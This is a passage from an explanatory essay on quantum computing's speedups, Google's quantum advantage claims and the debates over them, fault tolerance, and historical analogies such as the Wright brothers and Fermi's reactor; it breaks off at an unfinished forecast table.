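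The Space Shuttle comparison goes slightly too far. A car can't reach orbit however long it drives, but an ordinary computer can compute anything a quantum computer can, given enough time. How quickly that time grows depends on the problem.

### Shor's factoring and Grover's search

Shor's 1994 method works because factoring has a hidden structure. To factor a number *M*, one picks a smaller number *a* and divides *a*, *a*², *a*³ and so on by *M*. The remainders repeat with some period *r*. For *M* = 15 and *a* = 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then 7 again, so *r* is 4. When *r* is even, *a*^(*r*/2) − 1 and *a*^(*r*/2) + 1 often share factors with *M*. Here they are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5.

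An ordinary computer can do every step easily except finding *r*, which is extremely large when *M* has hundreds of digits. A quantum computer can hold all the powers in one combined state and make them interfere. Contributions that don't fit the period cancel, and an ordinary computer can work out *r* from what remains. For a number with *n* binary digits, the whole procedure takes very roughly *n*³ steps.

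Lov Grover's 1996 method searches a list with no useful order, such as a telephone directory when you have the number and want the name. An ordinary computer checks about half of the *N* entries on average. Grover's method begins with every entry at the same amplitude, 1/√*N*, where the square of the amplitude is the probability of reading that entry. Each early step raises the right entry's amplitude by about 2/√*N*, and after about 0.8√*N* steps it is close to 1. This gain is called quadratic because the number of steps is roughly the square root of the number an ordinary computer needs.

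In 1997 Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani proved that no quantum method can search an unstructured list much faster than Grover's algorithm. Citing their paper, ÉTS's *Race Car vs. Blimp or Classical vs. Quantum* notes that researchers don't expect quantum computers to solve NP-complete problems efficiently. These include many scheduling and routing puzzles, where an answer is easy to check but apparently hard to find. In an older article, *The Limits of Quantum Computers*, Aaronson adds that quantum computers would face many of the same limits as ordinary ones in chess and theorem proving. These limits would apply even to a quantum computer that never made an error.

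He told Hindustan Times that the two most impressive quantum speedups, for breaking some kinds of cryptography and for simulating quantum mechanics, are still the ones people knew about 30 years ago. He also said that a quantum computer has no advantage for 90% of tasks, though the 90% sounds more like a figure of speech than a count.

Grover's modest gain is more firmly proven than Shor's enormous one. Shor's method factors large numbers far faster than the best method found so far for ordinary computers, but nobody has shown that ordinary computers can't do it quickly.

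### Where a slow machine breaks even

Quantum machines are unlikely to match the clock speeds of ordinary ones soon, as Intro to Quantum's *The background* points out, and error correction slows them further. In a hypothetical example, an ordinary step takes a billionth of a second and a quantum step takes a thousandth of a second, a million times longer.

For a search that takes *N* ordinary steps or √*N* quantum ones, the two machines draw level when

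*N* = 10⁶ × √*N*, so √*N* = 10⁶ and *N* = 10¹².

When the list is just long enough for the quantum computer to match the ordinary one, each needs about 17 minutes. On any shorter list, the ordinary computer is faster. The quantum computer becomes a thousand times faster only when the list reaches 10¹⁸ entries, which takes it 12 days and the ordinary computer 32 years.

A problem might need 2ⁿ steps on an ordinary computer but *n*³ on a quantum one. At *n* = 35, the ordinary computer is still faster, taking 34 seconds while the quantum computer takes 43. At *n* = 36, the ordinary computer takes 69 seconds and the quantum computer 47. By *n* = 100, the quantum computer takes 17 minutes and the ordinary one about 40 trillion years.

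Less favourable assumptions hurt the search far more:

| Assumption | Break-even for *N* against √*N* | Break-even for 2ⁿ against *n*³ |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum step a million times slower | *N* = 10¹² | *n* = 36 |
| Quantum step a billion times slower | *N* = 10¹⁸ | *n* = 47 |
| Quantum step a million times slower, and a million ordinary processors share the work | *N* = 10²⁴ | *n* = 58 |

If each quantum step is a billion times slower than an ordinary one, or if the quantum computer is competing with a million ordinary processors, the search on which both take the same time lasts 32 years. Few customers would wait that long for a result that ordinary computers could deliver just as soon.

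The gap in real factoring is smaller than the gap between 2ⁿ and *n*³, because the best ordinary method, the number field sieve, takes far fewer than 2ⁿ steps. For a number of 2,048 binary digits, a common size for encryption keys, the usual formula gives roughly 10³⁵ steps for the sieve, while *n*³ for Shor's method is about 10¹⁰. With the slow quantum step, the break-even point moves from 36 binary digits to somewhat over 200, still far below the size of a real key.

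Both calculations concern the same quantum computer, with the same physical principle and the same slow step, yet it is a poor way to search most lists and an excellent way to factor large numbers. The physical principle therefore can't explain the difference. The critical factor, to use Bartha's term, is how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the particular problem. Candles and light bulbs don't differ in that respect, so nobody could work this out by comparing them.

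The vehicle comparisons do a little better. In ÉTS's version, a race car speeds around inside a maze while a much slower blimp reaches the end first by another route. Shor's method does roughly the same, but the picture doesn't show which problems have such a route. Heinosaari at least includes this uncertainty in his comparison. In the VTT speech, he says that the world of computing problems might be like Central Finland, which has lakes everywhere, or like Satakunta, where a float plane is useful but can't go everywhere. The worst case would be the Sahara, but he says there are already signs that computing problems aren't like that.

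### Who would pay for the answer

Even a computer that can do something qualitatively new needs people who want that done. Aaronson conceded in the comments on his post that quantum computing looks like a colossal waste if you compare its commercial value today with the money spent on it, but added that classical computing, nuclear power and heavier-than-air flight all looked that way once. A commenter named Vladimir, who says he is or was a computational condensed matter physicist, replied that each of those had an obvious qualitative advantage over what already existed. He wrote that quantum computing has one too, since it can efficiently simulate how a quantum system changes over time, but that he knew of no case in which that ability is commercially valuable by itself.

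Aaronson had suggested that quantum computers might improve the Haber–Bosch process, which makes most of the world's fertiliser. Vladimir objected that a chemist looking for a better catalyst usually wants to know a ground state, the state in which the electrons have the lowest possible energy. Simulating how an arbitrary state changes over time doesn't provide it. Quantum computers can measure energies with a method called phase estimation, but it needs a good guess at the ground state to start from. If the guess contains the true ground state with probability *p*, the method takes about 1/*p* attempts to find it.

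Suppose a molecule has many similar parts, and the starting guess has a 90% chance of being right for each part independently. The chance *p* that the whole guess is right is 35% for 10 parts, about 1 in 38,000 for 100 parts, and too small to be useful for 1,000. The starting guess then brings back the exponential growth in computing time that the quantum computer was supposed to remove. Real molecules may not behave this way, but someone has to show that the interesting ones don't.

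Vladimir also argued that an exact energy has to change a decision. If the usual approximation ranks a catalyst second and the quantum computer ranks it first, chemists would probably have tested it anyway. The quantum computer makes a difference only when the approximation was so wrong that nobody would have tested the catalyst. He pointed out that this requirement conflicts with the need for a good starting guess, which is most likely to be available where the ordinary approximations are already good and there is least to correct.

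Aaronson answered that he is not a chemist, but that chemists whose honesty he trusts range from cautiously excited to very excited. He said they care about how systems change over time, such as reaction rates, and that even for ground states they often expect to do better than Grover's quadratic gain by improving on a guess. Vladimir replied that reaction rates also need an interesting state to start from. An algorithm can also beat Grover's gain and still take time that grows exponentially.

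The two men disagree less than this suggests. Vladimir granted that a large fault-tolerant machine would be a "qualitatively different tool" and said it would be very odd if people found nothing new with it. But he denied that known algorithms give good reason to expect major commercial uses soon after fault tolerance arrives. He has the better argument on that point, because Aaronson's reply mostly reports what other experts expect. However, his argument applies only to the algorithms known today, and someone may find better ones.

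Vladimir also tried to measure whether physicists want the results that quantum computers already produce. In October 2025 the company Phasecraft posted two papers on quantum simulations of the Fermi–Hubbard model, a standard simplified description of electrons in a solid. Vladimir asked ChatGPT to find later papers on the two-dimensional version of the model. It found 38, and none cited either Phasecraft paper. This is weak evidence, because only nine months had passed and a chatbot did the counting, but it is more than most people on either side have offered.

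Nicole Holzmann, a quantum chemist who has spent several years looking for industrial uses of quantum computers, raises a related problem about the baseline in *From Promise to Practice* (2026). She explains that the exponential gain usually claimed for chemistry is over very accurate classical methods such as full configuration interaction, which considers every way of placing the electrons in the available orbitals. With 20 electrons in 20 orbitals, half of each spin, there are about 34 billion ways, and with 40 in 40 there are about 2 × 10²². Exact classical calculation soon becomes impossible, and a quantum computer could in principle go much further.

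Industrial chemists rarely attempt the exact calculation, though. For electrons they mostly use density functional theory, an approximation that in its standard form takes computing time roughly proportional to the cube of the number of electrons. Compared with that method, a quantum computer would offer more accurate answers but no exponential speedup, and it would probably need far more resources. According to Holzmann, many industrial workflows skip electron calculations entirely and use empirical models or simple regressions, because these are fast and robust.

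She sees the best opportunity in strongly correlated materials, where the electrons affect one another too much for approximations that need little computing power to work well. Mott insulators are an extreme example. Simple theory predicts that they conduct electricity, but they don't. Industry has explored such materials relatively little because it had no tool that was both accurate and affordable. This is a better argument for new uses than the one from the light bulb, because it identifies tasks at which existing tools fail. It doesn't show how many of those tasks are worth the cost of a quantum computer.

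Codebreaking has a much clearer path from calculation to result, since factoring the right number breaks the key. But Holzmann calls it the exception, and its value will shrink as organisations switch to encryption that resists quantum computers. She also considers whether quantum computing might succeed scientifically but not industrially. It might then resemble the national facilities that supply researchers with neutron beams. A neutron source does things no ordinary microscope can, and scientists value it highly, but it depends on public money.

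### Language models as a new kind of computer

In June 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and a former head of AI at Tesla, gave a talk called *Software Is Changing (Again)*. He described large language models as a new kind of computer, which people program in English.

Language models run on ordinary digital chips, so they aren't new in physical principle. For the same reason, they don't change how the number of computing steps grows with the size of a problem in the way that Shor's method does. Where people already know a good method, a language model is often very inefficient. A pocket calculator multiplies two numbers with a tiny fraction of the operations that a large model uses to produce a single digit of the answer.

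Karpathy's claim makes most sense as a claim about uses. Nobody knew how to write rules for summarising an angry letter or turning a vague request into a working program, but training produced language models that can do both, which earlier software couldn't. Anyone who doubts this can try the models, whereas the new uses people expect from quantum computers are mostly still forecasts.

His historical comparisons were instead about the business of supplying the models, and could be true even of a technology with nothing new about it. He likened language models to utilities because developers spend heavily to train a model, as a power company does to build its grid, and then charge by the amount used. When the leading models go down, he said, the world has something like an "intelligence brownout". He also likened them to chip factories, because training is expensive and depends on closely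 held knowledge.

He thought the comparison with operating systems, the software that manages a computer's memory and runs its other programs, fitted best. The model acts as the processor, and the text it can take into account at one time is its working memory. He likened the state of the field to computing in about the 1960s, when computers were so expensive that many users had to share one from a distance. If anything, this makes language models look like the same kind of thing as earlier computers, at an earlier stage.

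The comparisons with electricity and earlier computing also suggest opposite futures. Many factories once generated their own electricity and later bought it from central power stations, while computing moved from shared machines to personal ones. Karpathy said that personal computing for language models hadn't really arrived because it didn't yet make economic sense, though he saw early signs of it on small home computers. One advantage of sharing is that a data centre can read a model's billions of numbers out of memory once and use them for many people's requests, while a home computer has to read them all for one person.

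## The Wright brothers' first flight and the first claims of quantum advantage

Until 2019, the case for quantum computers as a new kind of machine rested almost entirely on theory. That October, Google reported in *Nature* that its Sycamore chip had finished in 200 seconds a calculation that Google estimated would take the best supercomputer 10,000 years. The physicist John Preskill had named such an event "quantum supremacy" in 2012, though many researchers now prefer "quantum advantage". People explaining why the result mattered repeatedly compared it to the Wright brothers' first flight, near the village of Kitty Hawk, North Carolina.

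MIT Technology Review reported that William Oliver of MIT compared the milestone to Kitty Hawk at a conference in September 2019, before news of Google's paper came out. He made the comparison again in *Quantum computing takes flight* (2019), the commentary that *Nature* printed with the paper. ZME Science quotes him as saying that the Wrights' aeroplane was not the first vehicle to fly and solved no pressing transport problem, and that its importance lay in "what the event represented, rather than what it practically accomplished". Netburn (2019) also quotes that phrase in *What Google's 'quantum supremacy' means for the future of computing*. Pichai's remark to MIT Technology Review about the 12-second flight was just as limited, and he made it before IBM disputed the result.

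In *Why Google's Quantum Supremacy Milestone Matters*, an article for *The New York Times*, Aaronson (2019) wrote that Google's calculation "only needs to prove a point", like the Wright Flyer in 1903 or Enrico Fermi's nuclear chain reaction in 1942. He had helped develop the theory behind such experiments and had reviewed Google's paper for *Nature*. He was addressing scientists who had argued since the 1990s that qubits would always be too fragile to control. He had been more careful a month earlier, in *Scott's Supreme Quantum Supremacy FAQ!*. There he wrote that people who think useful air travel is impossible don't have to change their minds when they see a small wooden aeroplane stay up, but they certainly shouldn't be reassured by it.

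None of the three said that the chip was useful or used the comparison to predict a date. Preskill was even more reserved, telling Netburn that it was "an incremental step" and that people now had a powerful device and didn't know what to do with it.

### Four flights in one morning

The Wrights first tried to fly with an engine on 14 December 1903. Wilbur took off down a slope, climbed too steeply, stalled and hit the sand after three and a half seconds. The brothers didn't count this as a flight. Three days later they laid their launching rail on level ground and faced the machine into a wind of more than 20 miles an hour. Orville flew first, for 12 seconds and 120 feet. They took turns for three more flights, and on the last Wilbur covered 852 feet in 59 seconds. A gust then rolled the parked machine over and wrecked it, and it never flew again.

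SJSU iSchool's *Is quantum supremacy a flying car?* says the first flight lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet, but those are the figures for the fourth. The difference matters a little because the fourth flight, though rarely mentioned, is better evidence of control. The first, by Orville, was a series of lurches because the front elevator was too sensitive. The fourth, by Wilbur, began the same way but steadied for several hundred feet.

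Orville later explained why that morning's flight was a first. The machine carried a person, rose under its own power, flew forward without losing speed, and landed on ground as high as its starting point. Each condition rules out some earlier attempt. Gliders had carried people but had no engine, and the attempt of 14 December had started down a slope. Maxim's steam machine had risen off its track, but nobody could have steered it.

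In July 2026 Aaronson also emphasized control. A commenter had proposed a less flattering comparison for quantum computing, in which the Wrights' prototype can only hop for five seconds while experts debate whether hopping over a fence makes it superior to a car. Aaronson answered that the real flight lasted only 12 seconds, and that it mattered because the brothers had mostly solved the problem of keeping an aircraft stable. He compared this to current progress in keeping qubits stable. His argument explains well why the 1903 flight was important, but the comparison fits recent work on error correction much better than it fits Google's 2019 chip, which corrected no errors.

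### Two hundred seconds on 53 qubits

Sycamore has 54 qubits arranged in a grid. Each connects to four others, according to *Google Takes a Big Step Toward Quantum Computing*. One qubit didn't work, so the experimenters used the other 53. They picked a sequence of operations at random, applied it in 20 rounds, read out a string of 53 zeros and ones, and repeated the same sequence millions of times. Interference makes some strings more likely than others. The task, called random circuit sampling, is to produce strings with the right bias.

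There are 2⁵³ possible strings, about 9 quadrillion, so in practice none comes up twice and Google couldn't compare frequencies. Instead, a classical computer calculates, for each string *x* that the chip returned, the probability *P*(*x*) that a perfect machine would have returned it. The average of 2⁵³ × *P*(*x*) is about 1 for strings chosen uniformly at random and about 2 for a perfect quantum computer, which returns the likely strings more often.

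Sycamore's average was about 1.002. In *Quantum supremacy*, Aaronson describes the output as roughly 99.8% noise and 0.2% the intended distribution. But with 5 million strings, chance alone moves the average by about 1/√5,000,000, or 0.00045, so the excess of 0.002 was more than four times the expected fluctuation. Each string took about 40 microseconds, so all 5 million took about 200 seconds.

Google never made that check on its hardest circuits, because calculating *P*(*x*) was too much work for its classical computers. It measured the signal on similar circuits that were easier to simulate and assumed that the same signal was present in the hard ones. The largest task it checked directly took 130 seconds on a million processor cores. Aaronson's main complaint as a reviewer was that this verification was indirect, though he found the assumption plausible. Google put its raw outputs online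 in case someone could check them later.

IBM disputed the estimate of 10,000 years in *On “quantum supremacy”*. It argued that Summit, then the world's most powerful supercomputer, could do the job in 2.5 days and with far greater fidelity, since it would calculate the distribution exactly. Google had assumed a method that saves memory, whereas IBM proposed writing all 9 quadrillion amplitudes to disk. At 8 bytes each, they would fill 72 petabytes, and Summit had 250. IBM didn't run the calculation. Quanta Magazine (2019) reported that Google stood by its figure but that several experts thought IBM was probably right.

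Still, 2.5 days is about a thousand times as long as 200 seconds. Aaronson preferred to compare the number of operations. The count was about 5 billion on the chip and 2 × 10²⁰ on Summit, which is 40 billion times as many.

The remaining gap didn't last either. In 2022 Feng Pan, Keyang Chen and Pan Zhang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences used 512 graphics processors to draw a million samples from Google's hardest circuit in about 15 hours, with a slightly stronger signal than Sycamore's. They estimated that one of the newest supercomputers could do it in a few dozen seconds, faster than the chip. That summer, in a blog post headed "Ordinary computers can beat Google's quantum computer after all", Gil Kalai, a mathematician who has long doubted that quantum computers can work, linked to Aaronson's *Summer 2022 Quantum Supremacy Updates*.

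### A record that someone else can take back

On 17 December 1903, five local men watched the Flyer leave the ground with a man on it, and no later improvement in another means of transport could show that it had not flown. Google's headline claim, however, depended on how quickly classical computers could do the same task, and that kept changing after the experiment was over.

Google made two claims. The first was that a programmable 53-qubit chip behaved as quantum mechanics predicts, which resembles the claim that an aeroplane flew. Later classical simulations don't undermine that claim, and may confirm it by allowing people to check the old outputs. The second claim was that no classical computer could match the chip's speed, which is no longer true for the 2019 circuits.

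The Wrights' Flyer did not have to beat the best existing aircraft at any task to count as a milestone. It would have failed that test, since in October 1901 Alberto Santos-Dumont had flown a powered airship from the edge of Paris around the Eiffel Tower and back, about 11 kilometres in half an hour. Google set itself a harder test in this respect, because its first demonstration had to outperform classical computers, which were already a mature technology.

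Van Meter (2013) anticipated this in *Quantum Computing's Classical Problem, Classical Computing's Quantum Problem*. He asks the reader to imagine a Garden of Eden without classical computers, where even a modest quantum machine would be a marvel. In reality, it has to compete with machines like Japan's K computer, which had 88,128 processors with 760 million transistors each. If a tenth of those transistors switch on each tick of a 2-gigahertz clock, the K computer performs about 10²² logic operations a second, or 3 × 10²⁸ in a month.

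Most supercomputer users also accept approximate answers, so classical programmers can use shortcuts. Van Meter concludes that quantum computers need problems where approximation is useless, such as factoring, or where the classical computation grows too fast for any supercomputer, such as simulating quantum systems. Random circuit sampling belongs to the second group, although nobody had a use for its results.

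He expected classical machines to run into physical limits, because erasing information gives off heat and transistors can't be thinner than an atom. Physics sets no comparable limit on better methods, and IBM used one in its reply to Google. By using the disks of an existing supercomputer, IBM cut Google's estimate from 10,000 years to 2.5 days, an improvement of more than a millionfold.

Aaronson took all this calmly. He compared quantum supremacy to the eradication of measles, which people can achieve, lose and achieve again. He had never expected it to be like a moon landing, which happens once and is then clear to everyone. The computer scientist Boaz Barak suggested to him that IBM was like Garry Kasparov, the chess champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. Even if Kasparov had won that match, he would have lost to a computer soon afterwards.

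The reasoning is that each extra qubit doubles the work of brute-force simulation. About 20 more qubits would therefore cancel IBM's millionfold gain, since 2²⁰ is about a million. Even 55 qubits would have overflowed Summit's disks, and 60 would have needed some 30 Summits.

But a larger circuit without error correction also has a weaker signal. If a circuit had twice as many operations as Sycamore's, with the same error rates, its signal would fall from 0.002 to 0.002², or four parts in a million. The number of samples needed to detect a signal *F* grows roughly as 1/*F*², so at 40 microseconds a sample, the minimum sampling time would rise from 10 seconds to about a month. When a commenter on *My New York Times op-ed on quantum supremacy* raised this problem, Aaronson (2019) replied that Google had a real quantum speedup but not yet a scalable one. Better chips and better simulations can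 therefore keep competing for a while, but only fault tolerance can settle the question for circuits of any length.

### The dispute over *The NISQ Trap*

Amit Hagar, a philosopher at Indiana University, counts more than thirty such announcements from four American-listed firms since 2018. In *The NISQ Trap* (2026), he argues that the firms have been repeating the same cycle. NISQ stands for "noisy intermediate-scale quantum", Preskill's 2018 name for machines with too many qubits for easy simulation and too much noise for long computations. With one clear exception, Hagar writes, classical researchers have answered every flagship demonstration within eighteen months by reproducing it, showing that it had an exploitable structure, or proving a theorem that covered it.

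Hagar also offers a mechanism. A circuit consists of layers of operations, and noise gradually erases the effects of the early ones. A theorem by Mele, Angrisani and colleagues shows that under common kinds of noise, only the last few layers affect the measured averages, and the number of these layers grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of qubits. Experimenters therefore choose circuits with few layers or a helpful mathematical structure, because those survive the noise, but classical algorithms also do well on such circuits. One of Hagar's examples is a set of IBM experiments on a chain of magnetic atoms, a model that Hans Bethe solved exactly in 1931.

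Aaronson replied within days, in the blog post discussed earlier for its chemistry. He and Hagar first disagree about random circuit sampling, where experiments have advanced since Sycamore. Hagar concedes that nobody has reproduced the samples from Willow, the chip that Google announced in December 2024, but he still considers that experiment settled because of an October 2025 theorem on simulating noisy random circuits. Aaronson objected that the theorem's algorithm takes time exponential in the number of layers. Hagar answered in the comments that the main result avoids this by counting only the layers that noise hasn't erased. He said this makes the running time quasi-polynomial, meaning that it grows faster than any fixed power of *n* but far more slowly than 2ⁿ.

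The theorem describes how the running time grows for very large machines, which doesn't settle whether a machine of a given size can be simulated in practice. Suppose the running time is 2 to the power *c*(log₂ *n*)², for some constant *c*. With 100 qubits and *c* = 1, this is about 2⁴⁴ steps, or five hours at a billion steps a second. With *c* = 3 it is about 2¹³², which is worse than the 2¹⁰⁰ of brute force. The theorem also depends on an assumption about how correlations fade that researchers have supported only numerically. Hagar himself says that whether today's experiments fall within the algorithm's practical range is an open question. Nobody can yet simulate the experiment, so "closed" is too strong a word.

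Aaronson thinks that sampling experiments stopped being easy to simulate on classical computers about two years ago. His best example comes from the company Quantinuum, whose machine of roughly 100 qubits has error rates low enough to score on the order of 1 on a scale where Sycamore scored 0.002. This machine is barely noisy in the sense Hagar's argument requires.

Aaronson and Hagar mostly agree about verification. Aaronson warned in 2019 that at 100 qubits all the classical computers on earth couldn't check the samples, and he now calls this the central drawback of the method. Checking the output seems to be as hard as faking it. Hagar points out that cryptographers have designed ways for a classical computer to check a quantum one without simulating it, but that no advantage demonstration has used them. Aaronson concludes from these facts that the quantum machines are ahead, while Hagar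 concludes that nobody can certify this without extrapolating. Google extrapolated in 2019, and later simulations gave no reason to think the extrapolation was wrong. That favours Aaronson somewhat, though the gap between checked and unchecked circuits has grown since then.

Hagar makes one exception, for Google's 2025 experiment, Quantum Echoes. The chip runs a circuit forwards, disturbs a qubit, runs the circuit backwards and measures how far the disturbance has spread. This quantity, called an out-of-time-order correlator, is a number rather than a random string, so another quantum computer could in principle check it. Google claimed that the chip was 13,000 times faster than the supercomputer Frontier. The chip took 2.1 hours per circuit, so at that ratio Frontier would take about three years.

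Hagar grants that nobody has reproduced the result, then lists reasons for caution. Errors weaken the signal so much that the experimenters had to multiply it about twentyfold. They checked their results against exact answers only up to 40 qubits but claim an advantage at 65. One of the classical shortcuts in Google's supplement runs in minutes to hours per circuit. Google ruled it out because nobody can tell how large its error is at 65 qubits. That objection is reasonable, but the estimate of the device's accuracy at that size also relies on a model of its errors. Aaronson calls the experiment a strong candidate for verifiable advantage, and that qualified description seems right.

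The last disagreement concerns the Fermi–Hubbard model, in which electrons hop between the sites of a grid and repel one another when they share a site. Aaronson says that in two dimensions, the best estimates of some quantities now apparently come from quantum computers. (A reader noticed that his link led to a paper on the one-dimensional model, which is fairly easy to simulate.) Hagar discusses one of the two-dimensional experiments, which Phasecraft ran on Quantinuum's hardware. In April 2026, Oh and colleagues published a classical algorithm that reproduces the experiment's results when the repulsion is switched off. Where exact answers were unavailable, its results also matched earlier classical predictions rather than the experiment's corrected data, which is a reason to doubt those data. But with the repulsion at full strength, the algorithm would need about 10²⁵ samples, which would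 take 300 million years at a billion samples a second.

The repulsion makes the model hard and interesting, and Hagar accepts that the experiment's claim to be beyond exact classical simulation still stands. So his count of one exception depends on what he counts as a defeat. If a demonstration is defeated only when somebody matches all of it classically, his own paper leaves at least three undefeated: Willow's sampling, Quantum Echoes and the Fermi–Hubbard experiment with repulsion. His mechanism is still a good reason to expect that future claims will often shrink, but it doesn't show that they will all disappear, and Hagar allows that a later demonstration could break the pattern.

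### Fermi's reactor and what theory could promise

Aaronson's second comparison in 2019 was with Fermi's reactor. On 2 December 1942, in a squash court at the University of Chicago, Fermi's team pulled a control rod out of a stack of graphite and uranium and let a chain reaction grow. They held it to about half a watt, too little to light a torch bulb, and shut it down within half an hour. The reactor was even less useful as a source of power than a 12-second flight was as transport. But the physicists who watched already had a theory of what a bigger reactor would do, which was not true of the Flyer.

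The theory depends on a number *k*, the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. After *g* generations the neutron population has multiplied by *k*ᵍ. It dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is even slightly above 1. Neutrons escape through the surface of the stack, and a bigger stack has less surface relative to its volume, so *k* rises with size. Fermi's group had measured the materials in about thirty smaller stacks that could not sustain a reaction. They used these measurements, and readings taken as the big stack grew, to predict which layer would bring *k* past 1. The reactor reached about 1.0006, enough to double the population in some 1,200 generations.

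Error correction has a threshold of the same kind, since a bigger patch of qubits helps only if the physical error rate is below it. Sycamore's experiment didn't attempt error correction, so the threshold didn't apply to it. Google's small error-correction experiment of December 2024 is the closer match to Fermi's reactor. Aaronson more or less allowed for this in 2019 when he called error correction the missing equivalent of the transistor and placed the field in its "early vacuum tube era".

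So the theory of fault tolerance could do for quantum computing what neutron theory did for Fermi, provided that its assumptions hold. Under the threshold theorems of 1996, a quantum computation can be arbitrarily long if errors are rare enough, local and independent. Later versions allow correlated errors if the correlations fade quickly. Hagar stresses that quantum mechanics doesn't imply that noise behaves this way, and he thinks engineers have assumed that it does at large scales without measuring it.

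Correlations matter because an error-correcting code relies on several errors rarely happening at once. A surface-code patch of size 7 can fail when four errors fall in a line. If each error has a chance of one in a thousand and they are independent, a particular set of four has a chance of 10⁻¹². But suppose that once in a billion rounds some event, perhaps a particle striking the chip, disturbs the whole patch. Enlarging the patch then can't bring the failure rate below about 10⁻⁹ per round, and a computation of 10¹² rounds would fail about a thousand times.

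In the comments under Aaronson's post, Hagar cited a 2026 paper by Oda and colleagues on superconducting qubits, in which a model with time-correlated noise predicted the behaviour of several qubits seven times better than the usual independent-noise models. He also mentioned unexplained bursts of errors on Willow. He proposed a test that needs only one qubit, which would run for a long time without noise suppression so that experimenters could see whether the correlations in its noise die away exponentially or more slowly.

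Kalai goes further and conjectures that entangled qubits necessarily suffer correlated errors that would prevent fault tolerance. Aaronson says that experiments with 50 to 100 qubits have refuted this, because the chance of an error-free run equals the product of the success rates of the individual operations, as independence predicts. Kalai replied that this rate is not evidence about what errors occur in the other runs. His objection has merit, because if each operation fails independently but every failure scrambles all the neighbouring qubits, the product rule still holds and error correction may still fail. But the experiments do rule out some other patterns of correlated error. With a thousand operations and an error rate of 0.5% each, independent errors leave about 0.7% of runs clean. If the errors all occurred in the same runs, 99.5% would be clean, which is far from what experiments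 have found.

Aaronson answers more broadly that quantum speedups can be impossible only if every realistic quantum system has an efficient classical simulation, and that sceptics should describe that simulation. This is a strong reply to anyone who claims that quantum computing can't work, but Hagar says only that the noise conditions need checking, and a machine could fail to meet them for practical reasons without any new law of physics. Kalai suggested dividing the burden of proof, so that supporters must show that the engineering is within reach and sceptics must show that any obstacle is a law of nature. Hagar accepted this division, which seems fair.

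Fermi's small experiments were a better guide to his full-size reactor than a small quantum chip is to a large quantum computer. His small stacks contained the same graphite and uranium as the big one, and he measured in them the quantity that determined whether the big one would work. Researchers can measure the error rates of operations on a chip with a hundred qubits, but they can't learn from it how errors will be correlated across a million qubits with different wiring and cooling.

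Even Fermi's theory left out the effect of xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons. His first reactor, running at half a watt, had produced far too little of it to notice. But when the first full-scale reactor started up at Hanford, in Washington State, in September 1944, xenon made it lose power within a day, recover and lose power again. The reactor could still be used because its engineers had, as a precaution, built about 500 more fuel channels than the physicists' design required, and the additional uranium made up for the lost neutrons. A quantum computer can have a similar margin if its error rates are well below the threshold, but the margin helps only against disturbances that a larger code can correct.

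According to Hagar, the US Department of Energy now wants the next demonstration to use 150 to 250 logical qubits that can run 100,000 of the most demanding operations with an error rate of 10⁻⁸ each. About 999 runs in 1,000 would then be free of logical errors, compared with roughly 2 in 1,000 on Sycamore. Engineers could test for that with circuits whose answers they already know, and a better classical algorithm wouldn't invalidate the result.

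## How long from first demonstration to practical use

Governments with secrets to protect and investors want to know when a useful quantum computer will exist. One way to estimate this is to match quantum computing to a point in the history of an older technology and use what came next to predict its progress. For example, aeroplanes flew non-stop across the Atlantic 16 years after the Wrights' first flights, so quantum computers might do something equally impressive 16 years after their own first success.

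As a formula, the forecast is

date = *s* + *r* × *L*

where *s* is the year of the starting event in the new technology and *L* is the lag in the old one. The factor *r* allows for a difference in pace. It is 1 if the two fields move equally fast and 2 if the new one takes twice as long. The argument therefore needs matching starting events, matching finishing events and some reason to expect a particular pace. People who use it seldom mention *r*, which amounts to setting it to 1.

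### Lags in past technologies

| Starting event | Finishing event | Lag in calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| Powered flight, 1903 | Scheduled passenger service, 1914 | 11 |
| Powered flight, 1903 | Non-stop Atlantic crossing, 1919 | 16 |
| Powered flight, 1903 | More Atlantic passengers by air than by sea, late 1950s | about 55 |
| Transistor, 1947 | Pocket radio, 1954 | 7 |
| Transistor, 1947 | Microprocessor, 1971 | 24 |
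| Fermi's reactor, 1942 | Atomic bomb, 1945 | 3 |
| Fermi's reactor, 1942 | Power station supplying a grid, 1954 | 12 |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography, mid-1990s | Use in chip factories, 2019 | about 24 |
| Atomic layer deposition, 1960s and 1970s | Use in chip factories, 2000s | about 30 to 40 |

In their *Science* review *Challenges and opportunities for quantum information hardware*, Awschalom, Bernien and colleagues (2025) give extreme ultraviolet lithography and atomic layer deposition as a reason for patience. Extreme ultraviolet lithography prints circuit patterns with light of very short wavelength, and atomic layer deposition coats a surface one layer of atoms at a time. The most advanced chips depend on both.

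The lag for a single technology can vary widely depending on which use is counted. Fermi's reactor led to a bomb in 3 years and a power station in 12. The first nonstop Atlantic flight is also a doubtful example of practical use. John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a converted bomber carrying some mail, won a newspaper's prize and crash-landed in an Irish bog. Passengers could not buy a ticket to cross the Atlantic by aeroplane until Pan American's flying boats began service in 1939. By that measure, the lag from the Wright brothers' first flight was 36 years.

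The choice of starting event is just as uncertain. American government laboratories and chip companies began serious joint work on extreme ultraviolet light in the mid-1990s, but Hiroo Kinoshita had projected images with it in Japan about ten years earlier. Counting from that first demonstration gives a lag of well over 30 years. For atomic layer deposition, the lag of 30 to 40 years applies only to chips. It is shorter for display panels, whose makers were already using the technique in the 1980s.

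The causes of these lags differ too. The bomb came quickly because the US government spent about $2 billion on it, more than $30 billion in today's money, and built factories for two kinds of bomb before it knew that either would work. By comparison, venture capitalists invested $1.2 billion in quantum computing in 2023, according to *Quantum computing is reaching its make-or-break moment* (Becker, 2026). The microprocessor couldn't be built until someone had invented the integrated circuit. Extreme ultraviolet light took so long partly because chipmakers kept finding ways to manage without it. Anyone who applies one of these lags to quantum computing is assuming, usually without saying so, that its builders have similar money and a similar amount left to invent.

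### From 2001 to 2048

Google's quantum advantage claim of 2019 is one possible starting event for quantum computing, and its error-correction result of December 2024 is another. There are also older ones. Vasconcelos (2020), in *Quantum Computing @ MIT*, dates the first run of a quantum algorithm on real hardware to 1998, on devices with two qubits. Adding three of the lags to each start gives nine forecasts:

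| Start for quantum computing | Reactor to bomb (3 years) | First flight to Atlantic (16 years) | Transistor to microprocessor (24 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
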